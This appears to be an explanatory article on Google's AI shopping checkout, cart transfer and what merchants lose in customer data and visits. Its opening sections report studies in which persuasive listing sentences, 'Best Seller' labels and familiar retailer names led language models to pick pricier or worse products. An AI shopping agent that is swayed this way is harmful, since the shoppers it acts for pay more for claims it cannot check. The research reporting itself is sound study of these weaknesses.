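A single persuasive sentence can be worth a surprising amount. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two closely matched products and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. These are the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

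| Sentence in the listing | Price increase it offsets |
| --- | --- |
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |

The claim about experts would let the seller charge almost $20 more for $100 headphones before GPT-4o switched to the other pair. On a coffee machine, the same sentence offset a price increase of only 1.9%, so the experts' relevance had some effect on the model's choice, although the model could not check whether the experts existed.

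The results differed widely between models. The claim about audio experts was worth 14% with Llama 3.3 70B but only 1.6% with Claude Sonnet. The study tested no Google models, and GPT-4o is now old. Newer models may also be affected, but the exact percentages are a poor guide to AI Mode.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) gives an example with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. When asked for a stainless steel deep frying pan, the model first chose a three-layer pan for its even heating. When the researchers added labels such as "Best Seller" to another pan, the model switched to that one and cited the labels as a reason.

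Shoppers can influence which offer an AI agent chooses by stating what they care about. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), GPT-4.1 Nano had to choose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. Without guidance, it favored high ratings and chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to prioritize price, that share rose to only 70%.

### What this means for small shops

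A small shop may also lose a sale because of its name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,500 shopping requests and let them search the live web. They compared products that met the same requirements and rotated the search results so every product appeared in every position.

All 12 models favored products from Walmart. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model most relevant to Google, the advantage was 11 percentage points over a product from an average site. Walmart helped develop UCP, but that is unlikely to be the reason, because Target did too and only two of the 12 models favored it. Any test of whether Google favors its UCP partners will need to account for this preference, which could make Walmart appear more often even if Google gives its partners no advantage.

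The models sometimes preferred a familiar name to a better product. Across shopping, hotels and academic papers, the researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one. The models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favored site and the better one came from a disfavored site, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed.

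To check whether the name itself was responsible, Song and colleagues swapped the web addresses and shop names of two products without changing the descriptions. In shopping, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose a product 38.5 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a favored site.

Models probably do not disfavor most small shops. Of the 77 shopping sites that the researchers could rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model favored 7, disfavored 8 and showed no clear preference for or against the other 62. Many small shops appeared too rarely to rate. A shop that the model neither favors nor disfavors is still at a disadvantage when it competes with Walmart.

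The researchers also found that when a shopper had set a price limit and a listing gave no price, models sometimes inferred that a familiar retailer would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference for the favored site in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points, but every model still chose that site more than half the time. A small shop can therefore reduce a famous retailer's advantage by supplying a complete feed, but not eliminate it.

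The preference could also reinforce itself. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products from invented shops, where one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. If AI companies train future models on the choices of current ones, well-known retailers could gain an advantage even when their products are no better. Training on balanced examples removed most of an existing preference for Amazon, but only the companies that train the models can do this.

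Small shops also have more familiar disadvantages. They usually have fewer reviews, which made all three models in the imitation shop less likely to choose a product, and less money for ads or for a UCP connection that Google might not accept. Their best opportunity is probably in detailed requests. A specialist tea shop can explain better than a supermarket which kettle suits which tea, and it can give Google that information for free through the question-and-answer attribute.

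## Visits, sales and customer data when checkout moves to Google

A shop can make a sale through AI Mode without the shopper visiting its site. This matters to merchants because a visit often brings in more profit than a single order. For example, a shopper might ask AI Mode for a waterproof backpack and choose a $60 one from a small outdoor shop. The shopper can buy it on the shop's site, pay for it on Google, or add it to Google's cart and then transfer the cart to the shop.

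### One backpack, three ways to buy it

| What the shop gets | Click to the shop's site | Checkout on Google | Cart transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit | Yes, usually starting on the product page | No | Yes, starting at the cart or checkout |
| Browsing data | Everything the shopper does on the site | Only the checkout requests | What the shopper does after the transfer |
| Retargeting | Can include visitors who leave | No site visit to base it on | Can include people who leave after the transfer |
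| Add-on sales | Anywhere on the site | Only what Google shows | In the cart and at checkout |
| Contact details | When the shopper enters them | When the shopper presses "Pay with GPay" | When the shopper enters them |
| The order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Retargeting means showing ads to people who looked at a product and left without buying. It usually depends on a small file or piece of code that identifies visitors to the shop's site, so it doesn't work on people who never visit.

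According to Google, when a shopper checks out on Google, the shop has their rough location but doesn't get their email address until they press the payment button. If the shopper gives up before then, the shop knows what they nearly bought but can't email them a reminder. Many shops ask for an email address at the start of their own checkout so that they can send these reminders.

The shop also can't put a rain cover next to the backpack on Google's payment screen. It can list the cover as a related product in its feed, but Google decides whether to show it.

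As a hypothetical example of how much this might cost, suppose the shop earns $20 on the backpack and $5 on the rain cover. Of 100 people who reach its site ready to buy, 60 complete the order and 15 of those add a cover, for a profit of $1,275. If the same 100 people checked out on Google and nobody bought a cover, the shop would need 64 orders to earn at least as much. Google's checkout might well bring in the four extra orders, because the shopper's card and address are already saved.

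If the shop's emails later bring back 15 of its 60 customers, each for another $20 of profit, its total profit rises to $1,575. Google's checkout would then have to produce 79 orders to match it, assuming none of those buyers came back. Being able to reach customers again therefore matters more to a merchant than the missing rain cover.

### Google's promise that merchants keep the customer

Google tells merchants they will keep all of their "customer data and relationships". This is accurate for the order itself, since the shop gets the buyer's contact details and handles the order, as it would for a sale on its own site.

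But the shop can't keep data it never receives. On its own site, it would see that a shopper looked at three backpacks, read reviews of two and spent a long time on the size guide. If the shopper compares them in AI Mode instead, Google has that record and the shop gets a product identifier. An outdoor shop might use such records to decide which bags to stock next year, even if it never used them for targeted ads.

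Google says merchants can market to customers they gain through UCP, subject to the usual privacy and consent rules. In the same set of answers, however, it says it is still planning a way for shoppers to opt in to marketing during checkout. UCP already has an optional extension for passing on a shopper's consent choices, so the opt-in is missing from Google's checkout screen, not from the protocol.

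The missing box could limit marketing emails from shops that use Shopify's software. Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, the contract for selling through Google's checkout, allows these emails only if the shopper has expressly agreed to them, for example by ticking a box. This is stricter than US federal law, which generally lets a business email people until they opt out. A Shopify merchant could therefore be allowed to email a customer a receipt but not a newsletter.

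The merchant could still invite the buyer to subscribe on the order page, which Google links to, or with a card in the parcel. Both are likely to reach fewer people than a sign-up box at checkout.

The addendum also protects shoppers by limiting the use of billing addresses and card details to payment, customer support and fraud detection, and barring their use for personalizing or targeting ads. These limits are sensible, but they address only a narrow part of Owens's fear of pooled data because they don't cover what the shopper bought.

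The shop keeps its customer data, but Google also holds much of it, including a record of the sale. Under the addendum, the merchant must send Google the delivery status and tracking number. Google keeps the order information shown on a shopper's "My orders" page until the shopper asks for it to be deleted. Google may also learn about sales on a shop's own site, for example through the shop's ad tracking, but UCP makes the record a standard part of the purchase.

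When a regular customer pays on Google without linking an account, the retailer sees them as a guest until it receives their email address. By then the customer has already seen the price, so they could miss a member discount by choosing the quicker checkout. Identity linking would fix this, but Google's current guide to joining, *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*, still lists it as "coming soon".

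Google offers an alternative called embedded checkout, which displays the merchant's own checkout inside Google's page. It could preserve features such as the shop's marketing box, but Google reserves it for approved merchants with unusual branding or complicated checkouts.

### What cart transfer gives back

Cart transfer restores the visit at the end of the purchase. Google's *Cart API*, its introduction for developers, describes a one-way move from Google to a cart on the merchant's site that already contains the shopper's items. For the backpack, it works like this:

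1. The shopper adds the backpack to the cart on Google.
2. When the shopper chooses to check out on the shop's site, Google sends the shop the product identifier and the quantity.
3. The shop's server creates a cart and replies with a link to it.
4. The shopper follows the link and finishes the order on the shop's site.

The sample request contains no name, email address or location. The shop has to ask for those, but it can also ask about marketing, apply a coupon, let the shopper log in to a loyalty account, or offer the rain cover. Google presents upselling and cross-selling on the merchant's site as a benefit of cart transfer, which implies that merchants lose some of that opportunity when the sale stays on Google.

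The shopper arrives after choosing a product, though. They skip the product page, the size guide and the other backpacks, and the shop still learns nothing about how they chose. A shop that relies on well-written guides for its income benefits less from these visits than one that mainly wants to sell accessories.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about when Google first notifies the shop about a cart. According to one Chinese edition of the developer guide, Google's *购物车 API 实现*, Google stores the items and contacts the shop only when the shopper clicks to transfer them. According to another edition, Google's *购物车 API 实现* (2026), Google contacts the shop when the shopper clicks "Add to cart", although the introduction to that edition refers to a transfer. The first account is probably right, because the Merchant Center guide also describes Google's message to the shop as a test of what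 happens when a shopper transfers items.

If so, a shopper can leave the backpack in Google's cart for a month without the shop knowing. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) warned advertisers that these abandoned carts change retargeting and where the data is kept. If the cart were on the shop's own site, the shop could follow up with an ad or an email. With Google's cart, Google sends the reminder, an alert that the price has dropped or the item is back in stock. The easiest way for a shop to reach an undecided shopper may then be to cut its price.

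Cart transfer is much less work for merchants than full checkout. They don't need to connect a payment system or send Google order updates. According to Google's guide, merchants who offer only cart transfer can also skip the full product feed setup, product warnings and customer support information that native checkout requires. A small shop could start with cart transfer and add checkout on Google later.

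The screen layout will partly determine how many shoppers use it. *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sample cart on Google's help page with a "Buy now" button above a second button for checking out on the retailer's site. Google labels the picture as a preview, so the final design may differ. If it doesn't, the merchant's site will be the second option, even when the merchant would prefer that shoppers visit it.

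### The rollout from February to November

Google added these options over about nine months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| February | Google announces UCP checkout in AI Mode, with Etsy and Wayfair first |
| March | UCP gains functions for carts and live catalog data |
| May | Checkout reaches the main search results, and Google announces Universal Cart |
| September | Cart transfer starts to reach merchants through Merchant Center |
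| October | Universal Cart goes live in the US |
| November | Checkout on Google expands to Canadian shoppers |

Sources disagree on when checkout first went live, though February is more likely than January. Rijo wrote in his September guide that Target and Walmart switched it on in Gemini and AI Mode on 11 January, the day of the launch. But Google said that day that the button was coming "soon", and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Help Document On Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Checkout* (2026), published on 3 March, dates the announcement of checkout in AI Mode to February.

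The March functions addressed a weakness in the first version, which handled one product at a time. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands UCP With Cart, Catalog, Onboarding* reports that agents could manage baskets with several items and retrieve current product details. Both functions became part of the April edition of the standard.

The checkout button's move into the main search results in May mattered more for visits than its launch in AI Mode, because it reached people using ordinary search. Wayfair was again the first retailer, according to The Keyword. Later that month, Google said it would also bring the checkout to its ads, including Shopping ads on YouTube. A merchant could then pay for an ad and receive an order without the customer visiting its site.

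In the same announcement, Google promised checkout in Canada and Australia within months and in the UK later. It also planned hotel booking in AI Mode and food ordering from a conversation in Google Maps. These changes matter especially to hotels and restaurants, since many already pay booking and delivery sites for customers they would rather deal with directly.

Google then began offering cart transfer. *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site* (Southern, 2026) reported on 16 September that Google was rolling it out in a new section of Merchant Center, along with checkout testing and a trial of the YouTube ads. Google calls this section the UCP integration hub and was still rolling it out gradually to US merchants in early October. *Google Merchant Center UCP Integration Hub* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted Google's plan to open it to merchants in Australia and Canada next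 year. Canadian shoppers therefore got Google's checkout before most Canadian merchants got the tool for joining it.

Google introduced Universal Cart at its I/O conference in May and launched it in the US on 15 October. The cart tracks price drops, searches for promotional codes and works in Search and the Gemini app. Google's launch post, *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026), presented it as help with holiday shopping. Shoppers can pay inside the cart or, according to *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026), transfer it to the store's own site.

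The cart gives Google a list of what a person is considering across competing retailers, which individual shops have never had. If the shopper saves the $60 backpack and a similar one from a rival at $55, Google knows about both, while each shop knows at most about its own.

Constantin (2026), in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, noted that the cart had missed its summer target and that Google's list of further countries left out the European Union. She linked this to the €890 million fine that the European Commission imposed on Google in July under the Digital Markets Act, including €460 million for favoring its own services in results for shopping, hotels, transport and sports. The link is plausible because a cart inside Search raises similar questions, but Google has not said that the fine is the reason.

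### Lost readers and lost buyers

Most published figures about AI and lost clicks cover visits by people looking for information, not purchases through Google's checkout. Suppose the outdoor shop has a guide called "How to waterproof a backpack". If Google's AI answers the question, the shop loses a reader who may or may not have bought anything. If a shopper buys a backpack through Google's checkout, the shop loses the buyer's visit but still makes the sale.

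In July 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US research organization, published a study of about 69,000 Google searches made that March by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

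Pew observed real behavior but did not compare the same searches with and without a summary. Summaries appeared much more often for long searches and questions, and people who ask questions may be less likely to click whether or not they see a summary. Summaries probably explain some, but perhaps not all, of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates.

Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, tried to deal with this problem by comparing similar searches over time. It took 300,000 search terms, half of which produced AI Overviews, and compared their click rates before the feature launched with those in December 2025. It estimated that an AI Overview cut clicks on the top result by about 58%. The comparison group makes this a better test of cause than a simple before-and-after figure. But Ahrefs deliberately studied informational searches, so its result applies to the waterproofing guide and is weak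 evidence about searches like "buy 30-litre backpack".

AI Mode appears to keep people on Google even more effectively. In a 2025 usability study, the search analyst Kevin Indig recorded 37 people doing tasks in AI Mode. In the typical task, they visited no outside websites. He found that when people did click out, it was mostly because they wanted to buy something. The study was small and its participants knew they were taking part, but it is a useful clue. Buying something was one of the main reasons to leave AI Mode before UCP, and Google's checkout now removes that reason.

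Google disputes the general picture, and called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. In August 2025, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that total unpaid clicks to websites had stayed fairly stable over the previous year and that their quality had risen slightly. She did not publish the underlying figures, so outsiders can't check these claims.

Pew and Google could both be right. If 18% of 1,000 searches show summaries, Pew's click rates imply about 137 clicks on ordinary results, compared with 150 if none did. Google could make up for that 8% fall if people searched about 9% more often. Total clicks would then be stable, while sites whose pages the AI summarizes, such as the one with the waterproofing guide, would lose many of theirs.

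The lost readers matter to a shop because someone who reads the guide in March may remember the shop in May, or see its ads in the meantime. With both AI answers and checkout on Google, a customer could ask the first question, buy the backpack and have it delivered without ever seeing the shop's site.

None of these studies measured UCP. A merchant could measure how many visits UCP displaces with the same kind of randomized test as for ranking, comparing clicks, orders and repeat purchases. The merchant would also have to separate Google's requests from ordinary visits in its data. Google's purchase requests carry a label beginning "Google/UCP", but the requests it sends to test the connection carry a different label.

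### How checkout performed inside ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether shoppers want to pay inside an AI comes from Google's competitor OpenAI. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout starting in November 2025, according to Search Engine Land. In March 2026, Daniel Danker, who runs product and design at Walmart, told WIRED that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) for these products was a third of the rate for products that required a click to Walmart's site.

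PPC Land called this one of the first hard performance figures from a major retailer, and it is striking because Walmart had good reason to want the feature to work. However, it isn't a clean experiment, because different products were for sale in the two places and people who click through to Walmart may already be keener to buy. These differences could explain some of the gap, but it is large enough that they may not explain all of it.

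Danker's explanation, reported in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026), was that customers worried that buying items one at a time would bring them five boxes instead of one. They often already had other items in their Walmart cart and didn't want to split the order. This complaint is about Instant Checkout's design, so it doesn't show whether people would use a better version.

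Other retailers were also disappointed. Etsy told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout had not produced many sales, though ChatGPT was sending useful traffic to its sellers. Instacart said only a very small percentage of its orders started with AI agents. Expedia reported fast-growing traffic from AI search and high conversion rates, but said travelers preferred to book with a brand they trusted. All three were happy for AI to find customers but wanted to complete the sale themselves.

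They also had an interest in saying so, since retailers prefer to keep control of the checkout. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the research company Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer wants the chance to show customers its other products, and that without it the retailer becomes a commodity business that only fills orders.

OpenAI's account is less detailed but consistent with this. It announced its change of course on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), which was mainly about helping people compare products. Modern Retail cites an earlier report by The Information that OpenAI's staff had noticed people researching purchases in ChatGPT but not buying there. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists further difficulties, including keeping product data accurate and connecting loyalty schemes.

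Walmart's replacement resembles cart transfer with a linked account. The company put its shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and planned to do the same in Gemini. According to The Paypers, shoppers log in to Walmart, their carts stay synchronized, and they pay in Walmart's system. This solves the problem of the five boxes and lets Walmart keep the customer's history. A small shop is unlikely to have its own assistant, so simple cart transfer is the realistic option for most merchants.

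### Results and adoption of UCP

Google's checkout may do better than OpenAI's Instant Checkout did. Many shoppers already have a card saved with Google, and Universal Cart lets them order several items from the same shop at once. Retailers can choose to support checkout on Google, cart transfer or both. Walmart, which abandoned Instant Checkout, is one of the retailers in Universal Cart.

As of early December 2026, neither Google nor any retailer appears to have published a conversion rate for UCP. Google says its checkout "may" reduce the number of abandoned carts, which is reasonable but unproven. Merchants in the program can see how many of their shoppers drop out at each stage on the analytics page of the hub in Merchant Center, so some of them must already know whether the checkout helps.

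In March, Gap chose to sell directly inside Gemini and Google's AI search while many other retailers were pulling back. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) described the decision as an early test of whether shoppers would change their habits. If Gap reports its results, they will be more informative about UCP than Walmart's experience with ChatGPT.

It is also hard to tell how many shops have adopted UCP. A picture caption in Rijo's September guide gives the number as "just 26 sites", without explaining who counted or how. Someone could produce such a number by checking a list of websites for the profile that UCP merchants publish at a fixed address. The result would depend heavily on the list, and a profile shows only that a shop has set up the protocol, not that Google has switched on its "Buy" button or that anyone has used it.

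The figure of 26 does not show how many shops sell through Google. *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by October, Universal Cart worked with Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and many Shopify merchants. Even a modest number of those Shopify merchants would take the total past 26. The count also predates the hub's general rollout, so whatever it measured, it was probably out of date by December.

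Shopify said in March that millions of its merchants could now sell inside AI chats such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but with checkout on their own sites. That figure counts shops that could receive a customer from an AI, not shops that have Google's checkout or have made a sale through it. Google has not published its own total, and it still reviews each merchant's connection before the "Buy" button goes live.
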